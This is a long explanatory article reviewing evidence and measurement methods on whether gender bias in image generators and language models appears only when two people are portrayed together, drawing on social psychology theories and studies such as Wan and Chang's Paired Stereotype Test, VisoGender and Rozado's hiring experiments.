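# Does gender bias appear only in interaction? Two-person and single-person tests of generative models

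## What does it mean for bias to appear only in interaction?

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing material and produces new text, images or sound. A user steers it with a prompt, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as any input, such as text or an image, that the system processes to generate an output. Three kinds of generative model matter here. A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written prompt. A large language model takes text and writes text, such as a story, a reference letter or an answer to a question. A vision-language model, also called a multimodal large language model, accepts images as well as text and writes text, so a user can give it a photograph and ask for a story about the people in it. Many current products do all three jobs, so the input and output in a particular test are what matter.

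In this field, gender bias means a stereotyped link between gender and a role, a trait or a treatment. For example, a model may make the boss a man, describe the woman as warm, or side with the husband in a quarrel. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) define gender bias in pictures as an "over-generalized association between social identities and specific gender traits", where an identity can be a job or a rank. They consider a model fair if it is equally likely to draw a man or a woman, whatever the job or rank.

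Some researchers instead compare a model's pictures with labour statistics and ask whether the model exaggerates the real imbalance, according to the survey *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024). A model that matched the real share of women among hospital nurses would pass this test but fail Wan and Chang's. The survey also separates two directions of bias. In one, the prompt leaves gender open and the model fills it in unevenly. In the other, the prompt states the gender and the rest of the output, such as the clothes or background, shifts with it. In most of this work, researchers count only two genders and assign them by how a figure looks.

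### What a test with one person measures

In a typical single-person test, researchers add a job to a template such as "a photo of a". They generate several pictures for each job, have people or a second model classify each figure as a man or a woman, and compare the shares across jobs. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) is a recent example with 965 pictures. Men appeared in 93.0% of the pictures for male-typed jobs (those that statistics or stereotypes link with men) and in 22.5% of the pictures for female-typed jobs.

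Such results can be summarized by the association gap, which is the share of women in female-typed roles minus the share of women in male-typed roles. A gap of zero means that role and gender are unrelated. If every figure not classed as a man was a woman, the gap in those 965 pictures is 77.5 minus 7.0, or 70.5 percentage points. So a test with one person per picture can find a large bias.

The association gap differs from the headcount, which is how many men and women a model draws in total. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measured only the headcount, in 3,200 pictures. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew men in under 15% of its pictures, whatever the wording. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men for "a person", "a human being" and "an individual", but mostly women for "someone". The pooled figure of 61.5% women doesn't describe either model. Because no prompt named a job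 or other role, the pictures can't show whether either model links gender to roles.

Researchers have also tested text generation with a single person. In one test described by UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, they gave language models the start of a sentence that mentioned a person's gender and let the models finish it. About one in five completions was sexist or misogynistic, according to UN News' *AI getting women wrong* (2026).

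### The manager and the assistant

A two-person test puts two people in the prompt or image, so the model must portray both, compare them or choose between them. A mixed-gender pair consists of a man and a woman, and often only their names indicate their genders. Researchers in this area argue that such pairs can bring out a bias that the same model doesn't show with either person alone.

In an invented example, an image model is asked for 100 pictures of a manager and draws 50 women and 50 men. It does the same when asked for 100 pictures of an assistant. When it is asked for 100 pictures of a manager and an assistant together, every picture contains one man and one woman, but the man is the manager in 80 of them.

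| Prompt | Women among managers | Women among assistants | Women among all figures | Association gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Both together | 20% | 80% | 50% | 60 points |

The bias shows only in the role assignment, meaning which of the two people the model puts in which role. Counting women does not reveal it, because half the figures are women in both rows, and in the pairs this would be true even if the man were always the manager. A single picture does not reveal it either, because any picture of one man and one woman in these roles must either follow the stereotype or reverse it. The evidence is the 80–20 split over many pictures.

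Suppose, though, that the model had drawn women as 20% of its lone managers and 80% of its lone assistants. The association gap would then be 60 points with either one person or two, and testing pairs would have added no information. A large gap in pairs is therefore not, by itself, evidence that bias appears only in interaction. That claim compares two measurements, so a study that reports only one of them can't support it.

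The word "interaction" also has two meanings here. In the social sense, two people interact when they work together, argue or raise a child. In the statistical sense, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the example, the link between role and gender depends on whether a second person is in the picture. This would be a statistical interaction even if the manager and the assistant stood side by side and ignored each other. Some experiments merely place two figures next to each other, while others have two characters cooperate or quarrel.

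### Where models meet more than one person

Many requests to these models involve several people. Wan and Chang mention advertising, where Coca-Cola has used the image generator Stable Diffusion. Fiction is another example. UN Women's *Artificial intelligence and gender equality* recounts that Beyza Doğuç, an artist from Ankara who was researching a novel, asked a generative model for a story about a doctor and a nurse. The model made the doctor a man and the nurse a woman, and it kept producing stereotyped roles when prompted further. This anecdote doesn't show what the model would have done with a doctor alone.

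Assigning people to teams is a less visible use, but it affects the people involved more directly. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) asked three language models to divide 28 invented students into four software teams of seven. In one version, the models saw only the students' names. The odds that GPT-4.1 put a man in interface design instead of core development were 0.12 times the odds for a woman. The figure was 0.05 for DeepSeek V3.2 and below 0.01 for GPT-5.2. These effects are very large, but every student competed with 27 others for a place. The experiment didn't include a test in which a model placed one student alone, so the results don't show how much of the effect comes from competition.

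The same could happen in relationship advice. A chatbot could give equally sensible answers when a wife and a husband each ask about their own plans, but favour one of them when those plans conflict.

### Three versions of the claim

Wan and Chang made the claim for image generators in 2024, using a method they named the Paired Stereotype Test, in which a prompt asks for one male-typed and one female-typed role in the same picture. The design was unusual at the time; of the 22 test set-ups listed in Wu and colleagues' survey, only Wan and Chang's combines two professions. Xu and Wang (2025), in *From Individuals to Interactions*, applied the idea to vision-language models with GENRES, a benchmark of stories about a man and a woman. They argue that a model may treat a man and a woman alike when each appears alone, but stereotype them when they appear together at work or in a family.

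The claim has since hardened into something researchers cite as established. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, credit Wan and Chang with showing "a distinct, compounding class of bias that single-subject evaluations cannot capture". But there are at least three different claims in circulation:

- (a) Hidden bias: some biases don't show at all in a test with one person.
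- (b) Larger bias: bias is usually larger with two people than with one.
- (c) Understatement: single-person tests therefore systematically understate bias.

The papers switch between claiming hidden bias, which single-person tests miss, and larger bias, which those tests show to a lesser degree. Xu and Wang's abstract describes biases that are "not evident in single-character settings", but their introduction calls the same biases "less evident" there. Wan and Chang write that single-person settings cannot capture the biases they found, and also that their overall bias score is higher in pairs.

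Hidden bias is the easiest of the three to establish, because one good example is enough. For some outcomes it is true almost by definition, because we can't ask which of two characters is the protagonist, or which of two spouses is in the right, when there is only one. The more interesting case is when both kinds of test can measure something, such as the link between gender and the manager's job, and the result is zero with one person but well above zero with two.

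The claim that bias is larger in two-person tests than in single-person tests is about frequency. Supporting it requires testing many roles and many models, and using the same measure of bias in both kinds of test.

The claim that single-person tests systematically understate bias (c) is stronger still. It means that these tests measure the right quantity but give too low a figure, and that the error runs in the same direction across roles and models. A single-person test can't understate bias in who gets to be the protagonist, because it gives no figure for that. Claim (c) also doesn't follow automatically from (b). Two-person tests might produce larger numbers because they force a choice the model would not otherwise make, and it would then be unclear which number is distorted. Which figure is relevant also depends on how the model is used. For a company that only needs portraits of one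 person, it is the single-person figure, however the model behaves with pairs.

A second pair of jobs for the invented model shows how (a) can be true while (c) is false. When asked for one carpenter, the model draws a woman 5% of the time, and when asked for one nurse, it draws a woman 95% of the time, so the association gap is 90 points. When asked for both together, it again draws one man and one woman, and it makes the man the carpenter in 65% of the pictures, which gives a gap of 30 points. This model does have hidden bias, which appears with the managers and assistants. Yet the average gap over the two pairs of jobs is 45 points in both the single-person and two-person tests, because the single-person test misses the bias for managers and assistants but overstates it for carpenters and nurses.

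Real models sometimes move in this second direction. In Wan and Chang's pictures, pairing strengthened the link between men and male-typed roles but weakened the link between women and female-typed ones. Entezami and colleagues found something similar for headcounts when they generated 500 pictures from software-course material with GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4. Lone figures were predominantly male and light-skinned, while groups were generally balanced. Testing only the lone figures would have overestimated the imbalance in the groups. This counts against (c) for headcounts but leaves role assignment open, since a balanced group can still have a man at the head of the table.

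Results from stories are mixed, even within one experiment. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, write short stories set in 87 everyday places, with either one character or two of different genders. A second language model listed each character's main traits, and a trait counted as an association if it appeared significantly more often for one gender. Women had 169 associations when alone and 277 when paired with a man, while men had 113 when alone and 167 when paired with a woman. The pattern reversed when the experiment used religion instead of gender. Muslim characters had 968 associations alone and 832 in pairs, and Christian, Jewish and Buddhist characters also had fewer in pairs. These figures count distinct associations and don't measure how strong each one was.

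The words associated with women also changed. In stories about law and policy, one of the strongest associations was "determined" when a woman appeared alone and "nervous" when a man was also in the story.

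## Why would social psychology expect stereotypes to show between people?

Several theories could explain why a female character who is "determined" alone might become "nervous" beside a man. Social scientists developed them to explain how people judge and treat one another, so using them to make predictions about generative models requires extra assumptions. The theories also differ on when a second person should matter. In a well-known hiring experiment, people were less biased when they compared a man with a woman.

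### Status in mixed groups

Status characteristics theory, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues developed in the 1970s, describes groups working on a shared task, such as committees or project teams. A status characteristic is an attribute, such as gender or education, that a culture associates with being more or less respected and capable. The sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway, who applied the theory to gender, argues that these cultural beliefs create inequality mainly in relations between people, "by shaping people's expectations for themselves and others".

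According to the theory, members of a group don't know in advance whose ideas will be good, so they guess from status characteristics. They use only the characteristics that the situation makes salient. Gender becomes salient if it distinguishes the people present, as in a group of men and women, or if the culture links it to the task, as with repairing an engine or soothing a baby. Members then expect more from the people the status belief favours. Those people get more chances to speak, more credit for what they say and more influence over the result, which seems to confirm the expectation.

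If men and women work together on a task that isn't associated with either gender, the theory predicts a modest advantage for the men. The advantage should grow if the task is associated with men, and shrink or reverse if it is associated with women. In a group of women working on a neutral task, gender doesn't distinguish the members and isn't linked to the task, so it shouldn't affect who leads.

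The theory gives a reason to expect bias that a single-person test would miss. It holds that influence depends on the difference between what the group expects of one member and what it expects of another, and a person alone offers no such difference. But gender can still matter for a person alone. A woman applying for a job as a mechanic is entering work that the culture links to men, so gender is salient even if no man is present.

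Applied to generative models, the theory predicts that adding a person of the other gender should matter most for roles only weakly associated with one gender. For jobs strongly associated with one gender, a single-person test should already find bias, so the theory does not imply that bias appears only in interaction. The 965 single-person pictures described earlier did show a large gap.

The theory also allows for pairs in which the usual pattern weakens. *The gender system and interaction* (Ridgeway and Smith-Lovin, 1999) identifies two kinds of interaction likely to undermine the gender system, those in which women have more status or power than men and those between peers in which beliefs about men's and women's general competence play no part. A test that makes the woman the boss therefore measures something different from one that lets the model decide who the boss is.

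### Four kinds of relationship

Status is only one thing that can connect two people. In 1992 the anthropologist Alan Page Fiske proposed relational models theory, which holds that people everywhere build their relationships from four basic patterns. These "models" are patterns in people's minds, not software. A real relationship usually mixes several of them, but each example below isolates one.

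| Pattern | How people share or decide | At work | In a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | They treat what they have as common and keep no accounts | A team shares its tools and the credit for its work | Everyone eats from the same fridge |
| Authority ranking | One person ranks above the other and has more say | A manager sets an assistant's shifts | A parent sets a child's bedtime |
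| Equality matching | They take turns or divide things equally | Two colleagues alternate late shifts | Two parents alternate the school run |
| Market pricing | They use prices, rates or proportions | An employer pays by the hour | A couple splits the rent in proportion to income |

Xu and Wang used these patterns to vary the scenes in their GENRES benchmark. The theory classifies relationships but does not cover gender. It places a manager above an assistant, whether the manager is a man or a woman. To predict that the manager will be a man, researchers have to add a belief about who usually fills which position. Status characteristics theory is one source of such a belief.

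The classification is still useful for deciding what to test. Prompts about managers and assistants cover authority ranking but miss stereotypes about who cares for a sick relative or who pays for dinner. Equality matching leaves less room for stereotypes about rank, since both people contribute the same amount, but a model could still show the woman cooking and the man fixing the car.

### "Good" for a woman

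A second person might also matter because people may judge men and women against different standards. Social psychologist Monica Biernat describes this idea, known as shifting standards, in Biernat Lab's *Stereotyping and Social Judgment*. Observers may call a woman more aggressive than a comparable man because they judge her against the lower level of aggression they expect from women. Similarly, according to a research-grant summary on Grantome, "good" ability doesn't mean the same thing for a woman as for a man.

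Suppose a recruiter believes that men average 60 points on a leadership test and women average 50. The recruiter expects a particular man to score 66 and a particular woman to score 58. She is 8 points above the recruiter's average for women, while he is only 6 points above the average for men, so the recruiter may describe her as the more impressive leader despite predicting that he will score 8 points higher. The stereotype shows in the predicted scores, which put both people on the same scale, but not in adjectives, whose meaning shifts with the group.

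Experiments have found this pattern for several stereotypes, including the beliefs that men are more competent than women and that women have greater verbal ability. In research on hiring, judges rated a woman a better chief of staff than a man but expected the man to score higher on tests of job skills.

Someone who calls a woman a good leader may mean good for a woman, but asking them whether she or a man would lead better pushes them to judge both on the same scale. A language model that had learned to describe people the way humans do could write equally glowing references for a man and a woman, then choose the man when asked to pick one.

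However, whether the stereotype shows depends on the scale, not the number of people. A single-person test that uses salaries or predicted scores should also reveal it, while a two-person test that uses only a few adjectives about each person might hide it. Shifting standards are therefore a reason to distrust only those single-person tests that rely on subjective descriptions.

### Warm or competent

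People judge others mainly on warmth, which covers traits such as friendliness, and competence, which covers traits such as intelligence and being organized. Research on these two dimensions provides the most direct human evidence on how judging one target differs from judging two. When people assess a single target, a good impression on one dimension often improves the impression on the other, which psychologists call the halo effect. When they compare two targets, the one that seems more competent often seems less warm, which is called the compensation effect.

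Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, studied the effect with invented groups. Participants read lists of actions by members of two groups. One group's actions were highly competent and the other's were not, while both groups' warmth was ambiguous. Participants rated the more competent group as less warm.

In another experiment in the series, each participant saw only one of the two groups, and the result reversed. *Competence and warmth in context* (Kervyn, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2008) reports that these participants rated the competent group as warmer than the incompetent one. Adding a second group therefore changed the direction of the judgment as well as its size. The comparison did not involve gender, but its design is close to the one needed to test the claim about generative models.

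Kervyn and colleagues then ran a similar comparison with real countries. They asked 79 psychology students to rate Canada's warmth and competence on scales from 1 to 7. Some students rated Canada alone. Others first rated Brazil, which they saw as warm but less competent, or Japan, which they saw as competent but less warm.

| What students rated before Canada | Canada's warmth | Canada's competence |
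|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.50 | 5.58 |
| Brazil | 5.09 | 5.55 |
| Japan | 5.47 | 4.94 |

People rated Canada as more competent than warm after Brazil, and as more warm than competent after Japan. But the only statistically significant change from the ratings of Canada alone was a drop in competence after Japan. So even in a study that supports the compensation effect, comparison with Brazil made no reliable difference to the ratings of Canada.

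In *Compensation between warmth and competence*, Kervyn de Meerendré, Yzerbyt and Judd (2010) reviewed this research and concluded that the effect is limited to these two dimensions. When researchers added health as a third dimension, for example, they found a halo effect. Compensation might therefore explain why a generative model makes one character in a pair clever and the other kind, but not why it makes one older or richer.

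Applying this to gender also requires the stereotypes that men are more competent and women warmer. If a model makes the man in a story the clever one, compensation could then lead it to make the woman the kind one. But the model might also write two men as one clever and one kind. A difference in warmth between a man and a woman is therefore evidence of gender bias only if the same model treats same-gender pairs differently, or if the woman is consistently the warm one.

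Later studies made the distinction between judging one target and judging two less clear. In *An advantage of appearing mean or lazy* (Kervyn, Bergsieker and colleagues, 2016), 80 students each read five traits describing a single man. One trait was always "industrious", and the other four were either all warm or all cold. On a scale from 1 to 9, students rated his competence at 6.70 when he was cold and 6.13 when he was warm. The researchers suggest that the students silently compared him with an ordinary person.

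The two single-target results can both be right. In the 2005 experiment, participants had clear information about competence but had to infer warmth. In the 2016 experiment, they read clear descriptions of both traits, and a cold description made the same industrious man look more competent. Still, the 2016 result means that showing people only one target doesn't entirely remove comparison.

The order of the questions can also matter. Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt, in *The complexity of relations between dimensions of social perception*, had participants rate photographs of men and women on intelligence and warmth. Participants in one study rated all the faces on one trait before starting on the other, while those in a second study rated each face on both traits before moving to the next. The researchers expected the first procedure to encourage comparisons between faces and the second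 to encourage comparisons between traits. The relation between the faces' average ratings for intelligence and warmth changed sign between the studies. A test of a generative model could have the same problem if its two-person version asks different questions from its single-person version, or asks them in a different order.

### Relative measures of behaviour

Psychologists have also studied whether people's stereotypes and attitudes predict how they behave towards members of different groups. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when two categories, such as "women" and "warm", share a response key. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) combined 217 research reports with 36,071 participants to test how well IAT scores predict behaviour.

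On average, the link between measures of bias and behaviour was weak. In a model containing both types of measure, the coefficient was .14 for implicit measures such as the IAT and .11 for explicit measures such as questionnaires. Kurdi and colleagues found that the implicit results varied widely between studies. The link was stronger when researchers used relative measures of behaviour, with two groups present, than when they used absolute measures, with one group. Bai and colleagues later applied the distinction between relative and absolute judgment to language models.

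This is weaker support for two-person tests than it may seem. A stronger correlation doesn't mean that people behaved in a more biased way. An IAT score compares two groups, so it should correlate more strongly with a behavioural measure that also compares them. Relative measures also cancel out differences in people's general friendliness, which would otherwise weaken the correlation.

### When comparison reduces bias

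Evaluating a man and a woman side by side can reduce gender bias in hiring. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012), a working paper later published in *Management Science*, compared separate and joint evaluation of candidates. College students first did two rounds of a task, either adding numbers or finding words in a grid of letters. Then 554 students acted as employers and earned a dollar for each correct answer their chosen candidate had given in the second round.

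Employers knew each candidate's gender and first-round score, as well as the average score, which was 10. In separate evaluation, they saw one candidate, who had scored 9 or 10, and could choose that person or a random draw from the pool. In joint evaluation, they saw a man and a woman and could choose either one or the random draw. Men and women didn't differ significantly in performance on either task, so knowing a candidate's gender didn't help employers choose.

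Employers still used gender when they saw one candidate at a time. In the number task, 65% of employers who saw a man with a score of 9 chose him, but only 44% of those who saw a woman with a score of 10 chose her. When employers saw these two candidates together, 57% chose the woman and 3% chose the man. Across both tasks, 32% of employers who saw two candidates together chose the one the stereotype favoured, and 31% chose the other.

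Having three options instead of two explains part of the fall in the man's share, but not the rise in the woman's. Employers' beliefs also mattered more than dislike. When Bohnet and colleagues told other employers how a single candidate had done in the second round, the preference for the stereotyped gender disappeared.

They offer two explanations for the effect of joint evaluation. One is that comparison moves people from quick intuition to more careful reasoning. The other, which they set out in a simple mathematical model, is that a second candidate provides more information.

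Say an employer believes that men average 10.5 in the number task and women 9.5, and knows that the overall average is 10. Seeing a woman who scored 10 raises the employer's estimate for women towards 10, but not above it, so a person drawn at random from the whole group still looks slightly better than a woman. If the employer also sees a man who scored 9, which is lower than expected, the two scores together can push the estimate for women above 10.

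This happens if h < (τ²/σ²) × (10 − 9), where h is how far above the overall average the employer thinks men are (0.5 in this example), τ² is the variance of that belief, and σ² is the variance of individual scores. The standard deviation of first-round scores in the number task was 3.09, so σ² is about 9.5 and τ² would have to be above 4.8. An employer who believes in a half-point advantage would therefore have to be unsure of it by more than two points either way. People who hold a stereotype are probably more confident than that, so I doubt that updated beliefs about men and women explain much of the result. Employers more likely just compared the two scores.

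That would also reconcile the experiment with the theories that predict more stereotyping in pairs. Every pair the employers saw contained a better and a worse performer. When a prompt names a man and a woman but gives no record for either, gender may be the only difference between them, and status characteristics theory predicts that it will stand in for the missing record. Comparison seems to draw attention to whatever differs between the candidates, whether scores or gender.

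Information about individuals is not enough to prevent stereotyping, however. Employers in separate evaluation also saw a score and still favoured the stereotyped gender. Joint evaluation added a visible difference in performance. The experiment had no pairs with equal scores, so it did not test whether employers would have used gender to break a tie.

### From people to generative models

Some causes of these results have no obvious counterpart in a generative model. In status characteristics theory, the people who form expectations belong to the group and want it to succeed, but a model that writes about a team is not a member of it. If the model reproduces the pattern, it most likely learned it from people's stories, pictures and descriptions of men and women together. For a model to learn a bias that appears only in pairs, this material would have to contain stereotypes that are weaker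 or absent when people appear alone, and the human experiments don't test whether it does.

The usual explanations of the compensation effect have a similar problem. Schmitz and Yzerbyt, in *Direct and indirect dimensional compensation*, discuss four human motives: keeping good relations between groups, seeing society as fair, thinking well of one's own group and not looking prejudiced. A model belongs to neither group, but that alone doesn't rule out compensation. In one of their experiments, participants who belonged to neither of two invented groups still showed the effect, both in their ratings and in a reaction-time test.

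People's wish not to look prejudiced may have a rough parallel in models, because developers train them to avoid openly sexist answers. This training could improve descriptions of one person more than choices between two people, but the human research does not show that it does.

The hiring result may not carry over to generative models either. The employers had money at stake, and a model given two candidates' scores may not weigh them as a person would. Researchers can test this directly by giving a model pairs in which the man has the better record, the woman does, or the records are equal. Kervyn and colleagues had to compare different students because a student who has rated Japan can't forget it before rating Canada. A generative model keeps no memory between fresh sessions, so researchers can show it one person alone in one session and the same person beside someone else in another.

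## How can a test show that the second person changes the bias?

To test whether a second person changes the bias, researchers can measure the link between gender and role with one person in the prompt and with two, then subtract. But some common ways of counting produce a difference even when the second person has no effect on the model. Tests of image generators also lack a standard measure, as Wu and colleagues point out, so readers have to check what each experiment counted.

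### One gap minus another

Let G stand for the association gap, the share of women in female-typed roles minus the share in male-typed ones. It runs from −100 to 100 points, and a negative value means that the model reverses the stereotype. If G₁ is the gap with one person and G₂ the gap with two, the quantity at issue is

D = G₂ − G₁.

D is positive when pairing strengthens the link between role and gender and negative when pairing weakens it. Bias is hidden if G₁ is near zero and G₂ is well above it. The claim that pairing makes bias larger means that D is positive for most roles and models.

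Suppose an invented image model draws 100 lone mechanics, of whom 30 are women, and 100 lone receptionists, of whom 60 are women. G₁ is 30 points. The same model then draws 100 pictures of a mechanic and a receptionist together:

| Mechanic | Receptionist | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | 70 |
| Woman | Woman | 10 |
| Man | Man | 15 |
| Woman | Man | 5 |

Women are now 80 of the receptionists and 15 of the mechanics, so G₂ is 65 points and D is 35. G₂ can also be calculated as the number of fully stereotyped pictures minus the number of fully reversed ones, or 70 minus 5, because a picture of two women or two men adds the same number of women to each role.

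With 100 pictures per prompt, the 95% confidence interval for D runs from about 18 to 52 points. With 10 pictures per prompt and the same percentages, it would run from about −20 to 90, so the experiment couldn't show whether pairing had strengthened or weakened the link. Even the larger experiment would cover just one pair of jobs.

Both gaps must come from the same model, roles and measure. The measure can easily change by accident. Wan and Chang tried using BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, to label the gender of the figures. Its labels agreed well with human ones for pictures of one person, but hardly at all for pictures of two. If they had relied on BLIP, D would have mixed a change in the image generator with the labeller's errors. They mainly used human annotators, who agreed with one another equally well in both cases.

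### Counting pictures instead of people

The share of biased pictures expected by chance is different with two people than with one. This makes the share a problematic measure for comparing the two tests, though many readers will find it easier to grasp than an association gap.

If a model draws men and women equally often and doesn't link either to any role, half of its lone figures will fit the stereotype by chance. If it draws a mechanic and a receptionist together and picks their genders independently, the four combinations in the table above are equally likely, and three of them contain at least one figure who fits the stereotype. An experimenter who calls a picture biased if anyone in it fits the stereotype will therefore see the share of biased pictures rise from 50% to 75%, although the model has no bias.

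The chance rates also depend on how the model mixes genders. In every row below, the association gap is zero.

| What the model draws | At least one figure fits the stereotype | Both figures fit |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 50% | – |
| Two people, genders independent, half women | 75% | 25% |
| Two people, always one man and one woman | 50% | 50% |
| Two people, genders independent, 80% women | 84% | 16% |
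| Two people, always of the same gender | 100% | 0% |

Wan and Chang plotted the share of pictures that counted as biased when one stereotyped figure was required and when two were. They reported a notable increase over single-person pictures. They also state in their abstract that over 74% of images from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 show bias about gender and occupation. Neither result means much without the matching chance rate, which could be 25%, 50% or 75%.

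Their main measure, the Stereotype Score, avoids this problem because it counts people. It gives each figure 1 for fitting the stereotype and −1 otherwise. The average over equal numbers of male-typed and female-typed roles, multiplied by 100, equals the association gap.

### When every pair must be mixed

Using the association gap removes the false rise in the table, but not every effect of the design. Many two-person tests require one man and one woman, either by naming them in the prompt or by asking which of the two holds a job, and that requirement can enlarge the gap by itself.

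The invented model's lone mechanics are 70% men and its lone receptionists are 60% women. If it used the same percentages in pairs and chose each figure's gender independently, it would draw a male mechanic with a female receptionist 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6) and the reverse 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4). The remaining 46% would be two men or two women. If the prompt rules those out, the stereotyped arrangement makes up 42 of every 54 remaining pictures, or 78%. The gap between the stereotyped arrangement and its reverse rises from 30 points to 56, even though the model still uses the same percentages for each job.

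In general, under these assumptions,

G₂ = G₁ ÷ m,

where m is the share of pairs that would have been mixed anyway. Here that is 30 ÷ 0.54, or about 56.

People who use the model to draw couples or colleagues of different genders do get more stereotyped pictures, but the larger gap needs no social explanation. To show that the model responds to the relationship between two people, an experimenter should find a gap above 56, not just above 30. Under the formula, G₂ is zero whenever G₁ is zero, so a rule that every pair must be mixed can magnify a bias but can't create one. The rule therefore can't explain a clear case of hidden bias, in which the gap is zero for one person but not for two.

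### Ceilings and defaults

A test can also miss a real change when the single-person gap is already near its maximum. The association gap can't exceed 100 points, so a model with a gap of 90 for one person can gain at most 10 from pairing. A rise from 90 to 96 looks small next to the invented model's 35-point rise, but if every pair is mixed, exceptions to the stereotype fall from one picture in 20 to one in 50. Tests limited to strongly stereotyped jobs, such as carpenter and nurse, will tend to find small rises for this reason.

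Tests based on accuracy also have a ceiling. *VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) uses 690 photographs of people in 23 jobs. Some show a professional with an object, such as a doctor with a stethoscope, and others show the professional with a second person, such as a patient. A model had to choose "his" or "her" to complete a caption such as "the doctor and her patient". *VisoGender* measures bias as the accuracy for men minus the accuracy for women, so a negative figure means the model did better on women.

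| Model | One person: accuracy (difference) | Two people, same gender | Two people, one man and one woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP (larger training set) | 96% (−7) | 77% (−42) | 44% (−32) |
| GIT | 96% (−7) | 97% (−7) | 48% (−47) |
| BLIP-2 | 92% (−9) | 93% (+6) | 60% (+9) |
| SLIP | 77% (+14) | 51% (+12) | 34% (+17) |

Across all two-person photographs, the size of the difference grew for six of the eight models tested, stayed the same for SLIP and shrank slightly for BLIP-2. The increases don't necessarily mean that single-person tests understate bias, because high accuracy limits how large the difference can be. When a model averages 96% accuracy, its scores for men and women can differ by at most 8 points. OpenCLIP and GIT were already close to that limit with one person, so the easy photographs could hardly have shown a larger difference.

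The figures for GIT also show a model-wide default, a lean towards one gender whatever the role. In the mixed photographs, GIT chose the right pronoun for 24% of the male professionals and 72% of the female ones. It had only two pronouns to choose from, so it must have picked "her" for about 76% of the men, close to the 72% for the women. This default showed because GIT couldn't tell which person was the professional. It accounts for most of the 47-point difference in accuracy, so the difference isn't evidence that GIT links particular jobs to women.

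Image generators can have defaults too. A model that draws women 80% of the time for every job will produce many female engineers, which looks progressive, and many female nurses, which looks stereotyped, but its association gap is zero. Wan and Chang's single-person images showed mostly women in both male-typed and female-typed jobs. Researchers who look only at male-typed jobs could mistake a default for an absence of stereotypes, and a change in the default for a change in stereotyping.

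### Controls and the errors they remove

A model may favour whichever person comes first. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 language models choose between a man's and a woman's CV for the same job, and most of them tended to choose the first one listed. If an experiment always puts the man first, this tendency will look like a preference for men. Experiments can avoid this by running every prompt in both orders. Wan and Chang did so for pictures, placing each job once on the left and once on the right.

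One CV in a pair may be better than the other, so Rozado ran each pair twice, swapping the names so that each CV belonged once to the man and once to the woman. A test that uses stories can do the same by making Anna the manager and Tom the assistant, then swapping their roles. If Tom were always the manager, models might describe him as decisive only because they describe managers that way.

Even neutral labels need to be alternated between the man and the woman. Rozado hid the candidates' gender from the models by replacing the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B". Several models slightly preferred Candidate A. Since A was always the man, an analysis by gender would have wrongly shown a small preference for men. When Rozado alternated the labels, the models chose men and women equally often.

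*Same-gender pairs.* A model may give one character the lead in any story about two people, whatever their genders. To provide a baseline for this, Xu and Wang added pairs of two women and two men to their GENRES benchmark, using the same prompts. The baseline only helps researchers judge the size of the inequality between the characters. A model could have one clear leader in 90% of stories with every kind of pair and still make the woman the leader in nearly all the mixed ones, so researchers need to report who leads as well as how often there is a clear leader.

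When a question names a man and a woman and gives no evidence about either, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. If the model has to choose one, the test can't show whether it has a strong belief or only a slight preference. Some question sets, such as the BBQ benchmark, therefore include an "unknown" answer, though models may not use it. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four language models pairs of answers that followed instructions equally well but differed in style, such as in how assertive they sounded. The models could declare a tie, but did so for only 2% to 7% of pairs. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time.

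Models sometimes refuse to choose, and they may refuse more often in one condition than in the other. If a model must assign the jobs of mechanic and receptionist to a man and a woman 100 times, it might follow the stereotype 45 times, reverse it 15 times and refuse 40 times. The gap is then 50 points among its answers (75% minus 25%) but 30 points among all its responses (45% minus 15%). If the same model had a 40-point gap with one person and never refused, D would be +10 with refusals excluded and −10 with them included. Rozado excluded invalid answers, including refusals, but they made up only 0.4% of the total and could barely have changed the result. In picture tests, figures whose gender the annotators can't identify raise the same problem.

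Answer format is probably the easiest control for experimenters to skip, because it seems natural to rate one person but choose between two. Tripathi and colleagues found that the format matters a great deal even when gender plays no part. They took pairs of answers for which they knew each model's preference, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the models' direct choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores.

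The difference in units may be part of the reason. A model that scores one candidate 8.0 and the other 7.9 on a ten-point scale has a tiny preference. If it must choose between them and always picks the one it scored higher, the same preference becomes 100% against 0%.

In Rozado's study, the models chose women in 56.9% of the pairs, but when they rated each CV alone from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible. In the solo ratings, the model saw one candidate instead of two and gave a score instead of a choice, so either change could explain the difference. A third condition, in which the model sees both candidates and scores each one, would separate the two effects. Comparing these scores with the solo scores would show the effect of the second candidate, and comparing them with the choices would show the effect of the format. The models favoured women across the 70 professions,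 so the 56.9% describes a model-wide default. To find an association gap, researchers would have to compare male-typed with female-typed professions.

### Two people in a sentence, 2018 to 2020

Well before 2024, researchers were designing bias tests that involved two people. The early tests used coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to.

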